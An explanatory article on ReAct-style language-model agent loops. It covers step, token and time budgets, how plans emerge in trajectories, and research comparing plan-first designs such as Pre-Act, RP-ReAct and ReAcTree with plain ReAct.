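# How step limits and ReAct-style loops shape the plans and tool use of language-model agents

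## The ReAct loop and its step limit

A large language model takes in text and produces text. On its own, it cannot look up a fact, run a program or check whether a file exists. Engineers add these abilities by running the model in a loop. A surrounding program, called the harness or scaffold, sends the model a task. The model replies with a request to use a tool, such as a search engine or a command line. The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there. A language model that runs in such a loop, and so can respond to the effects of its own outputs, is called an agent. The harness also supplies the tools, controls what the model's input contains and determines when the loop stops.

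Nothing in the loop guarantees that it will end. A model can keep searching for a page that does not exist, or repeat the same two commands indefinitely. Many harnesses therefore have a step limit. A step is one pass through the loop and consists of a model call, any tool calls the model requests, and their results. When a run reaches the limit, the harness halts it, even if the task is unfinished. The full record of a run, with its reasoning, actions and results in order, is called a trajectory.

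The best-known version of the loop is ReAct, short for reasoning and acting, which Yao, Zhao and colleagues introduced in *Synergizing Reasoning and Acting in Language Models* (2022).

### Thoughts, actions and observations

Yao and colleagues start from the usual formal picture of an agent in an environment. At time t the agent receives an observation oₜ and takes an action aₜ. Everything that has happened so far is its context:

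cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

The agent chooses its action using a policy, π(aₜ | cₜ), which gives the probability of each possible action aₜ in the context cₜ. For a language-model agent, the policy is the model and the context is its input text.

What ReAct changes is the set of actions. Call the original set A. In the paper's question-answering experiments A had three members: search[entity], which returns the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page; lookup[string], which returns the next sentence on that page containing the string; and finish[answer], which ends the run. ReAct enlarges this set to Â = A ∪ L, where L is the space of language, so that any piece of text now counts as an action. An action âₜ from L is a thought. It does nothing to the environment, and so no observation comes back. It only extends the context:

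cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ)

The policy depends on the context, so a thought affects the probability of every later action without changing the environment. If the model writes that a page omits a birthplace and that a biography might give it, a search for the biography becomes more likely. Because the language space L is unbounded, a policy over the augmented action space Â is hard to learn from scratch. Yao and colleagues used a pretrained language model. In their tests, it did better with thoughts and actions than with actions alone on all four benchmarks.

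An invented question shows the loop at work: which river runs past the birthplace of the engineer who designed the Orvane Bridge?

| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need to find out who designed the bridge. | search[Orvane Bridge] | The Orvane Bridge is a steel arch bridge that opened in 1931. Its designer was Mira Tessel. |
| 2 | The designer is Mira Tessel. Where was she born? | search[Mira Tessel] | Mira Tessel (1889–1960) was an engineer from Kelborough, where she was born. |
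| 3 | The page on Kelborough should mention a river. | search[Kelborough] | Kelborough is a market town on the River Ansy. |
| 4 | The town is on the Ansy, which answers the question. | finish[River Ansy] | None; the run ends. |

Each query after the first contains a name that the model got from the previous observation, so nobody could have written all three queries in advance. The run takes four steps, three for the searches and one for the answer. With a limit of three, the harness would stop the run before the model could give the answer, even though the answer was already in its context.

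In the formula, each thought increases the time step t by one. The table follows the more common practice of counting a thought, the action after it, and the resulting observation as one step. For tasks with many actions, such as finding objects in a simulated house, Yao and colleagues let the model choose when to write a thought.

### The loop as a program

Stripped of detail, a harness of this kind looks like this:

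```
context = instructions + tool descriptions + task

for step in 1 .. step_limit:
    if tokens_used >= token_limit or time_used >= time_limit:
        stop("token or time limit")

    output = model(context)        # reasoning, then tool calls or an answer
    add output to context

    if output contains no tool calls:
        return output.answer       # final answer

    for call in output.tool_calls:
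        result = run(call)         # if the harness cannot recover: stop("error")
        add result to context

stop("step limit")
```

The model can choose to end the loop only by giving a final answer. OpenAI's *Running agents*, the manual for the company's agent toolkit, defines a final output as text of the expected type with no tool calls. This rule doesn't check whether the task is done, so an agent can declare itself finished too early, with budget left. Researchers call this premature termination.

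Systems differ in what they return to the user at the step limit. The toolkit in Anthropic's *agent loop* documentation returns an error label and no final text. OpenAI's raises an exception unless the developer has supplied a fallback message. After the last round of searching, *G-ReAct* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the model give a best-effort answer from the facts it has collected. The same run can therefore count as unanswered in one system and as a guess, possibly a correct one, in another.

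An error does not always end a run. If a harness refuses a tool call, for example, it can add the refusal to the context as an ordinary observation, and the model can try something else. The error exit is for failures that the harness does not pass back to the model, such as a malformed tool request or a tool timeout that the developer has chosen to treat as fatal.

How often each exit occurs depends on the model and the task. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) covers two models, DeepSeek and MiMo, each run three times on 41 tasks that involve exploiting software vulnerabilities. DeepSeek stopped on its own in 119 of 123 runs and MiMo in 114 of 123. The other nine MiMo runs hit a cap on output length. Of the other four DeepSeek runs, one filled its context and three ended in execution errors. No run ended at a step limit. Two models on one benchmark are too few to generalise from, but the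 counts show that a limit can be present and have almost no direct effect.

### Steps, tool calls, tokens and time

A step limit is one kind of budget, or allowance for a run. Budgets can be set in steps (model calls), tool calls (actions in the environment), tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) or wall-clock time. Tokens track computation and therefore cost, and wall-clock time is what a waiting user notices. Developers often set several limits at once and end the run when any one of them is reached. Yang and colleagues, for example, allow 100 model calls, 20 minutes and a context of 128,000 tokens in each round of search, with at most five rounds per question.

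The units do not convert at a fixed rate. Tokens in particular grow faster than steps, because every model call reads the earlier part of the trajectory again. Suppose the opening prompt has p tokens and each step adds k more. Step i then reads p + (i − 1)k tokens, and n steps together read

np + kn(n − 1)/2.

With p = 2,000 and k = 1,000, the model reads 65,000 tokens over ten steps and 230,000 over twenty, about three and a half times as many. Strands Agents, another agent toolkit, includes a warning about this compounding with its cap on total tokens. In practice the bill may rise more slowly. Anthropic's toolkit, for example, stores the unchanging parts of the input for cheaper reuse and replaces old messages with a summary when the context is nearly full.

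Caps on tokens and money are also less strict than a step limit. A harness can measure a response's token use and cost only after the response arrives, so a single long response can overshoot the cap. A step limit can't be overshot this way, which is part of its appeal, but it ignores the size of each step, so reading one line of a file counts the same as reading a whole manual.

### Why "30 steps" differs between systems

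The pseudocode allows a step to include more than one tool call. *W&D* (Lin, Liew and colleagues, 2026) generalizes the loop by replacing the single action at step t with a set of m calls, {Aₜ⁽¹⁾, …, Aₜ⁽ᵐ⁾}. The environment runs the calls in parallel and returns an observation for each, so the model receives m results after reasoning once.

In Anthropic's worked example, an agent repairs failing tests in four steps, which Anthropic calls "turns". It runs the tests in the first step, reads two files in the second, edits one of them and reruns the tests in the third, and reports in the fourth, making five tool calls in all. Some research harnesses allow only one action per step. The prompt in *DeReAct* (2026) requires exactly one thought and one action per response, and the harness in *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) acts only on the first action line in the model's reply.

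If a question asked for the populations of three named towns, an agent could send all three searches in one step. Parallel calls like these would not shorten the Orvane Bridge run, because each search there needs the result of the one before.

Lin and colleagues measured how the number of tool calls per step affects cost, time and the number of steps, using agents built on GPT-5, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Their detailed cost comparison covers 100 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. With one call per step, an agent reached 66% accuracy, cost about $103 for the set and took an average of 1,523 seconds per question. With three calls per step, it reached 68%, cost about $66 and took 904 seconds per question. The limit was 100 steps in both cases, but the average run took 45.7 steps with single calls and 23.8 with three, so the limit was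 a much looser constraint on the agent making three calls.

Differences in counting rules add a smaller discrepancy. Anthropic now counts the final text-only reply towards the limit, but according to an earlier version of the same Anthropic page, only turns with tool calls counted. A limit of 30 therefore allows 29 rounds of tool use before the answer under the current rule, and 30 under the old one. Those 29 rounds amount to 29 tool calls in a harness with one call per step, and at least 87 in a harness that requires at least three.

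Lin and colleagues use "step", "iteration" and "turn" interchangeably, while in OpenAI's developer guide one "application-level turn" is an entire run, including all its model calls. A reported limit is therefore hard to interpret unless the authors also state what they counted and how many calls each step could include.

### What has changed since 2022

The original agent ran on PaLM-540B, a Google model. In their main experiments, Yao and colleagues did not change the model's weights but used few-shot prompting to show it the format. They wrote example trajectories by hand, six for one set of questions and three for another, and put them in the prompt. The model then continued the pattern.

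Current commercial toolkits use native tool calling instead. The developer describes each tool and its arguments, and the model, trained on this convention, returns a structured request that the harness can execute without searching through prose for an action. The prompt needs no examples, and there is no need for a finish action because a reply without tool calls ends the loop.

The thoughts have also changed, from PaLM's imitations of the handwritten thoughts in its prompt to the long reasoning that developers now train many models to do before they act. OpenAI's harness can carry reasoning items into the next model call, and Anthropic lets developers adjust the amount of reasoning. Some researchers train models on the loop itself. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, on 1,898 search trajectories that cycle through reasoning, tool call and tool response.

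The underlying structure is still the one from 2022, and researchers still use it in plain form. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (October 2026) ran Qwen3.6-27B in what they call a deliberately minimal ReAct harness. They allowed 50 steps on GAIA, a set of research questions for general assistants, and on Claw-Eval, which simulates office work with email and calendars. They allowed 100 steps for the longer command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. They also capped every run at 100 tool calls and every model call at 16,384 new tokens.

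Kansal and colleagues sorted failed runs under five labels: step budget exhausted, tool-call budget exhausted, no final response, wrong answer, and exception. Only exhausted step budgets, wrong answers and exceptions appeared in the runs they report. The tool-call label is missing because their agent makes one tool call or gives its answer at each step, so it cannot reach the cap of 100 calls before it has used up its 50 or 100 steps.

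### Two kinds of test

A single-turn test scores one model response to one prompt, with no feedback from an environment. A typical example is an exam question with a known answer.

A multi-step evaluation puts an agent in an environment that responds to its actions, then scores the whole trajectory or its outcome. *E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026), for example, gives agents 323 tasks in simulated products, including a music service and a meeting planner, and compares the resulting database changes with the correct ones.

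An agent's trajectory can suggest a different result from the actual outcome. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent ends its run by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. Grading only the final message would miss any mismatch between the two.

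## How a plan takes shape inside the loop

In the simplest ReAct loop, an agent receives a goal and some tools but no plan. The finished trajectory still usually has a recognisable order, in which the agent finds one thing, uses it to find another, and acts on what it has found. This order is the agent's action plan, the sequence of intermediate goals and actions that it states or that a reader can recover from the trajectory. Researchers disagree about how much the agent's written thoughts contribute to this plan.

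### The jobs that thoughts do

In their example trajectories for question answering, Yao and colleagues wrote thoughts that do several different jobs:

| Job | Wording in the examples |
|---|---|
| Splitting the goal | "I need to search x, find y, then find z" |
| Extracting a fact | "x was started in 1844" |
| Recording that a page lacks the fact | "The paragraph does not tell x" |
| Changing the search | "maybe I can search/look up x instead" |
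| Drawing an inference | "x is not y, so z must instead be..." |

For household tasks, which take many more actions, the thoughts also record which intermediate goals are complete and which comes next. These tasks come from ALFWorld, a text game about moving objects around a simulated house. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024) reproduces one of the examples, in which the goal is to put a spray bottle on the toilet.

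In its first thought, the agent splits the goal into finding a spray bottle, taking it, and putting it on the toilet. In its second, it lists nine places where a spray bottle might be, including four cabinets and two sinks, and plans to check them one by one. Cabinet 1 holds a cloth and some soap, so the agent makes cabinet 2 its next subgoal and finds a spray bottle there. In the following thought, it notes the find and replaces "check the next place" with "take the bottle", so the seven unvisited places are no longer part of the plan. The agent then carries the bottle to the toilet.

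Only part of this plan came from the environment. The split into finding, taking and putting came from the wording of the task, and the list of places came from general knowledge about bathrooms. The observations determined where the search ended.

These handwritten thoughts show the intended behaviour, but thoughts from real runs are less tidy. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) compares successive thoughts in the trajectories of three coding agents and finds that most follow up or refine earlier ones. But one agent, RepairAgent, which ran on GPT-3.5, often repeated itself in failing runs. It wrote that the last fix had failed and that it needed a new one, without saying why the fix had failed or what to try next.

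### The 2022 experiments

To measure what thoughts add, Yao and colleagues prompted PaLM-540B with versions of their example trajectories that had parts deleted. One version left out the thoughts, so the examples showed only acting. Another kept only the thoughts, leaving out the actions and observations, so the model had to reason its way to an answer from memory.

| Success (%) | HotpotQA | FEVER | ALFWorld | WebShop |
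|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 29.4 | 56.3 | – | – |
| Acting only | 25.7 | 58.9 | 45 | 30.1 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 | 71 | 40.0 |

HotpotQA questions draw on two or more Wikipedia pages, and the score is the share of answers that exactly match the reference. In FEVER, the task is to judge whether Wikipedia supports a claim. WebShop is a simulated shopping site. The ALFWorld figures are for the best of six prompts, and ReAct averaged 57% across all six.

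On HotpotQA, adding thoughts raised the score by only 1.7 points, and the model scored higher still without tools. The best result, 35.1, came from running ReAct first and taking a majority vote among reasoning-only answers when ReAct produced no answer. Thoughts helped much more on ALFWorld and WebShop, where the agent has to keep track of a longer task.

The kind of thought also affected performance. In another ALFWorld test, Yao and colleagues limited the agent's thoughts to the state of the environment and what remained to be done. The best prompt of this type had a 53% success rate, compared with 71% for free-form thoughts. Without thoughts that broke the overall goal into subgoals, the agent often misjudged whether a subgoal was finished or what came next.

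Yao and colleagues also read 50 correct and 50 incorrect HotpotQA trajectories from each of two methods, ReAct and reasoning only, and labelled them by hand. These are the causes of the incorrect answers:

| Cause of failure | ReAct | Reasoning only |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning error, including repeated steps | 47% | 16% |
| Search returned nothing useful | 23% | – |
| Invented facts or reasoning | 0% | 56% |
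| Right answer, but not worded like the reference | 29% | 28% |

In this sample, access to Wikipedia eliminated made-up facts as a cause of failure, but it made the plan depend on what each search returned. When a search returned nothing useful, the model had trouble recovering and rephrasing it. The model also sometimes kept repeating the same thought and action, an early sign that models condition on their own errors. Yao and colleagues suspected that this happened partly because they had the model always choose the most probable next word.

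### Whether the thought causes the better action

The ablation does not identify the cause, because deleting thoughts from the examples also removes hints about the task and gives the model less text to reason in. In 2024, Verma and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by keeping the ALFWorld games and editing only the examples in the prompt. In one version, they put all the thoughts at the start instead of spreading them among the actions. In another, they replaced the thoughts with a placebo, a stock prompting phrase with no information about the task. They also swapped in examples from a different type of household task.

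| Success (%) | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ReAct examples | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| Thoughts gathered at the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50 |
| Placebo thoughts | 30 | 41 | 36.6 | 30 |
| One example from another task | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 60 |
| Both examples from another task | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 6.6 |

Verma and colleagues conclude that ReAct succeeded because the examples were similar to the query, and that the models were retrieving and adapting a solution they had just seen. The bottom row is strong evidence for this, because every model's success rate fell sharply when neither example matched the query, even though the task types share most of their actions. In a related test, GPT-3.5-Instruct's success rate fell from 52% to 9% when the examples showed how to place one object and the query asked for two.

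The evidence that the content of thoughts does not matter is weaker. Placebo thoughts did little harm to the three GPT models and even helped GPT-4, but Claude 3 Opus, the best of the four with the original prompt, dropped from solving 34 of 60 games to solving 18. The experiment also does not directly test whether a given thought changes the action after it, because the models still wrote their own thoughts during each game and nobody altered them.

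Current agents usually work without examples, so the finding about examples does not apply to them directly. The question of whether an agent's thoughts affect its actions is still relevant, and researchers can now test it on models that produce long reasoning before they act. The cleanest method is to hold the history of a run fixed, change the reasoning and see whether the action changes.

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, did this with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Their agent has to archive unlocked log files without touching locked ones. A background job occasionally flips the lock on a file and reports which file it changed, but not whether that file is now locked. The agent can always work this out from the history, but only by combining events from several steps.

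When Qwen3-8B answered directly, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule. With reasoning, the rate was between 1.4% and 2.3%. For Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning lowered the rate from 15.2% to between 3.4% and 4.8%. Most of the benefit came from reasoning at the current step and remained when earlier reasoning was removed from the context.

Mouseli and Moayedi then saved 400 decision points per model and filled the space for reasoning in different ways. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

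| Text before the action | Attempts that broke the rule |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 49% |
| A row of dots as long as the model's reasoning | 47% |
| Reasoning from a different run | 82% |
| A correct table of every file's lock and location | 32% |
| The model's own reasoning | 6% |

Each percentage is based on 28 to 101 attempts, but the differences are large. Extra length did not help. The correct facts helped only partly, because the model often moved files that the table listed as locked. The model did far better after reasoning that connected this particular history to a choice of command.

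In the most direct test, Mouseli and Moayedi used two histories that differed only in whether one file was locked at the start. Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file after its own reasoning. When given the reasoning it had written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 of 114 cases, and Qwen3.5-9B did so in 41 of 104. Swapping the reasoning had less effect when the file's lock status had changed since the start. It still changed what Qwen3-8B did, but Qwen3.5-9B moved the locked file in only 12 of 303 cases, compared with 7 when it used its own reasoning.

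The reasoning can therefore change the action, at least in these models, but it does not necessarily show when the model settles on one. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b in a small grid world with a key, a locked door and a goal. They cut off the reasoning at thousands of points and forced the model to choose a direction at each. The preferred direction changed six times on average, then stayed fixed from about halfway through the reasoning. In 753 decisions, the model also stated its choice explicitly in the reasoning. The preference had settled before that statement in all but about 0.1% of them, typically around 500 tokens earlier.

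Okcu and colleagues also transplanted partial reasoning from one decision to another, and the forced action tended to follow the transplanted text. So the early reasoning affects the action, while the sentence stating the choice mostly reflects a preference already formed. In three cases they describe, the agent walked into a wall even though the model, when asked separately, correctly answered that the way was blocked. Both October 2026 studies use small models in toy environments, and larger models may behave differently.

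### When thinking helps and when it hurts

A thought that influences the action can still make it worse, though having a scratchpad for thoughts helped in one test. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) tested agents that solve abstract grid puzzles. Removing the scratchpad lowered the share of puzzles solved within two attempts from 57.5% to 51.75% and cut the cost by 32%. The test doesn't show whether the scratchpad helped through its content or through the extra computation.

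In *Why Generate a Click?* (2026), by contrast, a web agent with 4 billion parameters scored 4.0 points lower and took seven times as long when its developers trained it to write a short thought before each action. The training data may explain some of this. For 43% of the steps, a model wrote the thought after being shown the correct action, so the agent was learning from after-the-fact justifications.

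The effect of thinking also depends on the type of action. In *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026), a thinking mode improved perception and planning for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus but lowered their success at precise movements such as alignment. Thinking can also keep an agent from using its tools. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes an agent that reasoned, wrongly, that a document was inaccessible and gave up without searching. Another agent confidently did a calculation without running code and got it wrong, whereas the same agent had run code when thinking was off.

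*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) reports a correlation that runs against these cases. Agents that thought at length and made few tool calls succeeded in over 70% of those calls and scored best overall, while agents that thought briefly and made many calls had lower success rates and lower overall scores. Stronger models might both think longer and make fewer calls, so this does not show that longer thinking caused the better calls.

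### Whether agents do what they say they will do

If thoughts steer single actions, a plan stated at the start might steer the whole run. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B. Each model wrote a plan, then worked through an ordinary ReAct loop with the plan in its context. A program checked whether every plan step it could score appeared in the trajectory in the stated order, allowing extra actions in between.

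On ALFWorld, agents kept to the plan in 22% to 27% of trajectories, depending on the model. The range was 28% to 45% on Mind2Web, a set of web tasks, and 12% to 25% on SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real software bugs. All three models did better on WebArena, another web benchmark, at 42% to 68%. Agents followed longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, they followed 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5% to 21% of those with six or seven.

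These figures need some caution because it is hard to tell whether an agent has followed a plan. Oota and colleagues had two people judge 100 of the ALFWorld trajectories. The two judges' agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.35, where 1 is perfect, and the program's agreement with them was about the same.

An agent can also have good reason to leave its plan. If it planned to search four cabinets and found the object in the second, it should skip the other two. A strict check of step order scores this the same as forgetting a step. A low score therefore shows that the stated plan predicted the trajectory poorly, but not whether the agent was right to depart from it, so anyone who wants to know an agent's plan has to read its actions as well as its opening statement.

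### Exploration and exploitation errors

Researchers can also detect planning failures from an agent's trajectory without reading what the agent wrote. At each step an agent can explore, by looking for new information, or exploit, by acting on what it already has. In *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a test that separates exploration failures from exploitation failures.

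The agent moves through a grid in which it learns about a cell only by visiting it. Some cells contain subtasks with meaningless names, and some subtasks become available only after others are complete. A subtask is pending if the agent has found it and can now complete it. What the agent ought to do depends on the situation:

| Situation | Useful targets | A wasted step counts as |
|---|---|---|
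| No subtask is pending | Unvisited cells | Exploration error |
| The final goal is pending | The goal | Exploitation error |
| Other subtasks are pending and no cells are left to explore | Those subtasks | Exploitation error |
| Other subtasks are pending and unvisited cells remain | Both | Both errors |

A step is wasted if it brings the agent no closer to any useful target. This rule alone would miss an agent that wanders back and forth between two targets, since every step brings it closer to one of them. Park and colleagues therefore add a staleness score, which they calculate over the path since the agent last made progress:

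S = c + e + n

Here c = |E| − |V| + 1, where E is the set of distinct connections between cells that the agent has used and V is the set of distinct cells it has visited, so c goes up by one whenever the agent closes a loop. The term e counts every use of a connection beyond the second, and n counts every visit to a cell beyond the second. For example, an agent shuttling between two neighbouring cells has |E| = 1 and |V| = 2, so c = 0. Its first two crossings aren't penalised, but the third is an error because it raises e to 1. When there are several targets, a step that raises S is an error even if it leads towards one of them. The method doesn't need a reference solution, because it penalises only steps that no sensible strategy would include.

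Across 13 models, a linear fit on the logarithm of the exploration error accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success rates, while the figure for exploitation errors was 0.6%. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the design of the task explains part of this contrast, because an agent that never finds the necessary subtasks cannot complete them, however well it uses what it knows. Models with the same success rate could still behave differently. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved every task, but in the second half of their runs Claude headed for known targets while Gemini kept visiting new cells.

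Adding one sentence to the prompt telling the agent to prioritise exploration raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 63% to 80%. A sentence favouring exploitation lowered it to 50%. GPT-4.1 reached 93% when the harness supplied a running record of the map and the subtasks, which suggests many of its errors came from losing track of where it had been.

Agents also explore too little in less artificial settings. In *You Know What I Mean* (2026), agents search for the item that someone in a conversation is referring to. In 70% to 92% of the stronger models' failures, the right item never appeared in the search results. When it did appear, the agents picked it 87% to 91% of the time. *Failing to Explore* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a numerical search task, where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct often settled early on a local peak and spent most of its remaining queries nearby. Simple scripted strategies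 beat the language models at every budget.

Agents can also err in the opposite direction. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five models a fixed number of noisy laboratory measurements to divide between new candidates and repeat tests. Three models used most of their measurements on repeats, while another, on simulated data, trusted single readings too readily. The three repeated fewer tests when they were given a list of untried candidates, so they had apparently struggled more to come up with new subgoals than to choose between them.

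Training for task success may make this worse. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B, when left to explore freely, discovered 28.5% of the important places and objects before such training and 18.8% after it.

### What "emergent" can and cannot mean

An emergent plan forms as the agent reacts to what it observes, without anyone having written it in advance. The term accurately describes the order of events in many trajectories, but it does not imply that the agent invented the plan from nothing.

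The clearest evidence comes from coding agents. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) ran four models in SWE-agent, a harness whose standard prompt contains instructions to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. When they deleted these instructions, Devstral-small still went through the four phases in order in most runs. GPT-5 mini followed much of the same sequence but often skipped reproduction, and DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 mostly went straight from finding the code to patching it. When instructed to patch the bug before reproducing it, Devstral-small still tended to reproduce it first.

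Liu and colleagues attribute these habits to training. If they are right, a plan that is absent from the prompt can still come from the many worked examples of bug fixing that the model learned from. This resembles what Verma and colleagues found in 2024, except that their examples were in the prompt.

Park and colleagues measured the effect of such prior knowledge in a small follow-up by replacing the meaningless names in their grid with the ingredients and steps of a pasta recipe. GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 15% to 45%, presumably because it knew what to look for. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite stayed at 25% and explored less effectively than before.

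An orderly trajectory also does not show that the agent ever had a complete plan. The loop requires only a next action, and a series of locally reasonable choices can look like a plan afterwards. The low match between stated plans and actual trajectories is consistent with this, but also with an agent that makes plans and keeps revising them.

The loop contributes the part of the plan that depends on observations. In the Orvane Bridge example, the question already implies the route from designer to birthplace to river, and the observations supply only the names.

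## Planning before acting compared with deciding one step at a time

A plain ReAct loop prompts the model only for its next action. Developers can instead build planning into the harness, with one stage that writes a plan or subgoal and another that carries it out. How much this helps depends largely on the information the planner has about the environment and on whether the harness enforces the plan.

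### Four designs

The simplest design is plan-and-execute. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, a planner model writes a complete list of steps, an executor (possibly a cheaper model) carries them out, and the planner writes a new list if a step fails. A stricter version follows the first list to the end without replanning.

*Pre-Act* (Rawat, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) keeps a single agent but has it write more at each step. The agent summarises what it has done, lists every remaining step up to the final answer, and then requests one tool call. After each observation, it writes the list again.

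*Reason-Plan-ReAct* (Molinari and Ciravegna, 2026) presents RP-ReAct, a system that divides the work between two agents. A planner sends one sub-question at a time to an executor, which runs an ordinary ReAct loop to answer it. The executor returns only the result, so failed tool calls never enter the planner's context.

In *ReAcTree*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) let an agent split its goal into subgoals and give each one to a new agent with its own context. This extends ReAct's action set from A ∪ L to A ∪ L ∪ E, where each expansion in E consists of subgoals and a rule for running them. The rule can be sequence, which stops at the first failure, fallback, which stops at the first success, or parallel, which runs every subgoal regardless of the results.

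| Design | Input to the planning stage | Output | When the plan can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full plan | Task and tools | Complete list of steps | Never, or after a failure |
| Pre-Act | Task, tools, actions and observations so far | Summary, remaining steps, one tool call | After every observation |
| RP-ReAct | Task and the executor's earlier results | One sub-question | After every result |
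| ReAcTree | One agent's goal and observations | Subgoals and a rule for running them | An agent can split its goal further, but cannot revise wrong subgoals |

### One task in two designs

In one of Choi and colleagues' household tasks, the agent has to make sure there is a wine and a juice on the coffee table. It doesn't know at the start that the wine is in a bedroom.

A planner that writes the full plan in advance has to guess where objects are. It might produce "go to the kitchen, open the fridge, pick up the wine, put it on the coffee table", followed by similar steps for the juice. If the fridge contains no wine, the third step fails. The run cannot recover unless the planner can replan, in which case it receives a report of the failure and writes a new plan with another guess about where the wine is.

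ReAcTree solved this task with Qwen 2.5 72B. The two main subgoals below come from the recorded run, and the levels under them are simplified:

```
a wine and a juice on the coffee table
└─ parallel
   ├─ move the wine onto the coffee table
   │  └─ sequence
   │     ├─ find and pick up the wine
   │     │  └─ fallback
   │     │     ├─ search the kitchen    → failure
   │     │     └─ search the bedroom    → success
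   │     └─ put it on the coffee table  → success
   └─ move the juice onto the coffee table → success
```

When the kitchen search fails, the fallback rule starts the next search, so a wrong guess about the location does not invalidate the rest of the plan. A plain ReAct agent given the same task stayed in the kitchen and never found the wine.

### What the three papers measured

Choi and colleagues ran 100 household tasks in which the agent sees only what is visible from where it is. These are the percentages of tasks completed:

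| Model | One full plan | ReAct | ReAcTree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 13 | 37 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 31 | 61 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 33 | 58 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 0 | 33 | 49 |

ReAct and ReAcTree both had two memory aids in this comparison, a record of where objects had been seen and a store of examples from past runs. Without either aid, ReAcTree still scored 31% to ReAct's 13% with the 72B model, but only 2% to ReAct's 7% with the 7B model. The smaller model apparently could not use ReAcTree's more complicated format without good examples.

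Much of the benefit came from being able to try alternatives. When Choi and colleagues allowed only sequences, the 72B model's success rate fell from 61% to 46%. ReAcTree also took longer than ReAct on 19 tasks that both solved. Llama 3.1 70B averaged 75 decisions and 199 seconds with ReAcTree, compared with 60 decisions and 109 seconds with ReAct.

Rawat and colleagues tested Pre-Act in simulated customer-service conversations. Across five scenarios, GPT-4-turbo reached the goal 32% of the time with ReAct and 64% with Pre-Act. The gain ranged from 6 percentage points for delivery queries to 57 for gift cards. GPT-4 played the customer and judged the result. The Pre-Act prompt requires a summary of past steps as well as a plan, so the experiment does not separate their effects. Rawat and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on Pre-Act examples, and it reached the goal 82% of the time,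 but they did not report results for a ReAct version trained on the same data.

The results for RP-ReAct are more mixed. Molinari and Ciravegna used ToolQA, a benchmark of questions that agents answer by searching documents, querying databases and running code. They took an easy and a hard question set from each of five domains. Averaged over four models from the gpt-oss and Qwen3 families, RP-ReAct was more accurate than ReAct on three of the five hard sets and two of the five easy ones. Compared with ReAct, its accuracy rose most on the hard questions about coffee prices, from 8% to 27%, and fell most on the hard questions about Yelp businesses, from 40% to 25%.

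Whether the prompt contained worked examples from the same domain explains the split better than difficulty does. ReAct won four of the five sets with such examples, and RP-ReAct won four of the five without them. This fits Verma and colleagues' earlier finding that ReAct depends heavily on examples similar to the query.

### Giving ReAct 100 steps

RP-ReAct also had a larger step budget. The ReAct agent could take 20 steps, while RP-ReAct's planner could take 10 and its executor another 10 for each sub-question, up to 100 steps in total. ReAct might therefore have lost simply because it ran out of steps.

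To check this, Molinari and Ciravegna reran ReAct with a limit of 100 steps, using gpt-oss-20b, the model with which ReAct had hit its limit most often. They reran only the questions that RP-ReAct had solved and on which ReAct had reached its limit. Performance rose by an average of only 4.8%. In the reruns that still failed, ReAct followed a wrong path, gave a wrong answer or used up all 100 steps. Molinari and Ciravegna conclude that extra steps don't help once the model has committed to a wrong path.

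That conclusion is stronger than the numbers support. The 4.8% appears to be in percentage points of accuracy over all the questions, rather than the share of reruns that succeeded. Averaging the published accuracies over the ten sets gives a similar gain of 4.4 points:

| Agent with gpt-oss-20b | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| ReAct, 20 steps | 8.8% |
| ReAct, selected failures rerun with 100 steps | 13.2% |
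| RP-ReAct | 24.2% |

The 4.4-point gain raised ReAct's low starting score by half and closed a little under 30% of the gap to RP-ReAct. On the hard coffee questions, accuracy rose from 13% to 29%, while RP-ReAct reached 44%. The reruns covered at most the 44% of questions that RP-ReAct had solved, so the 16-point gain means that at least 36% of the reruns succeeded.

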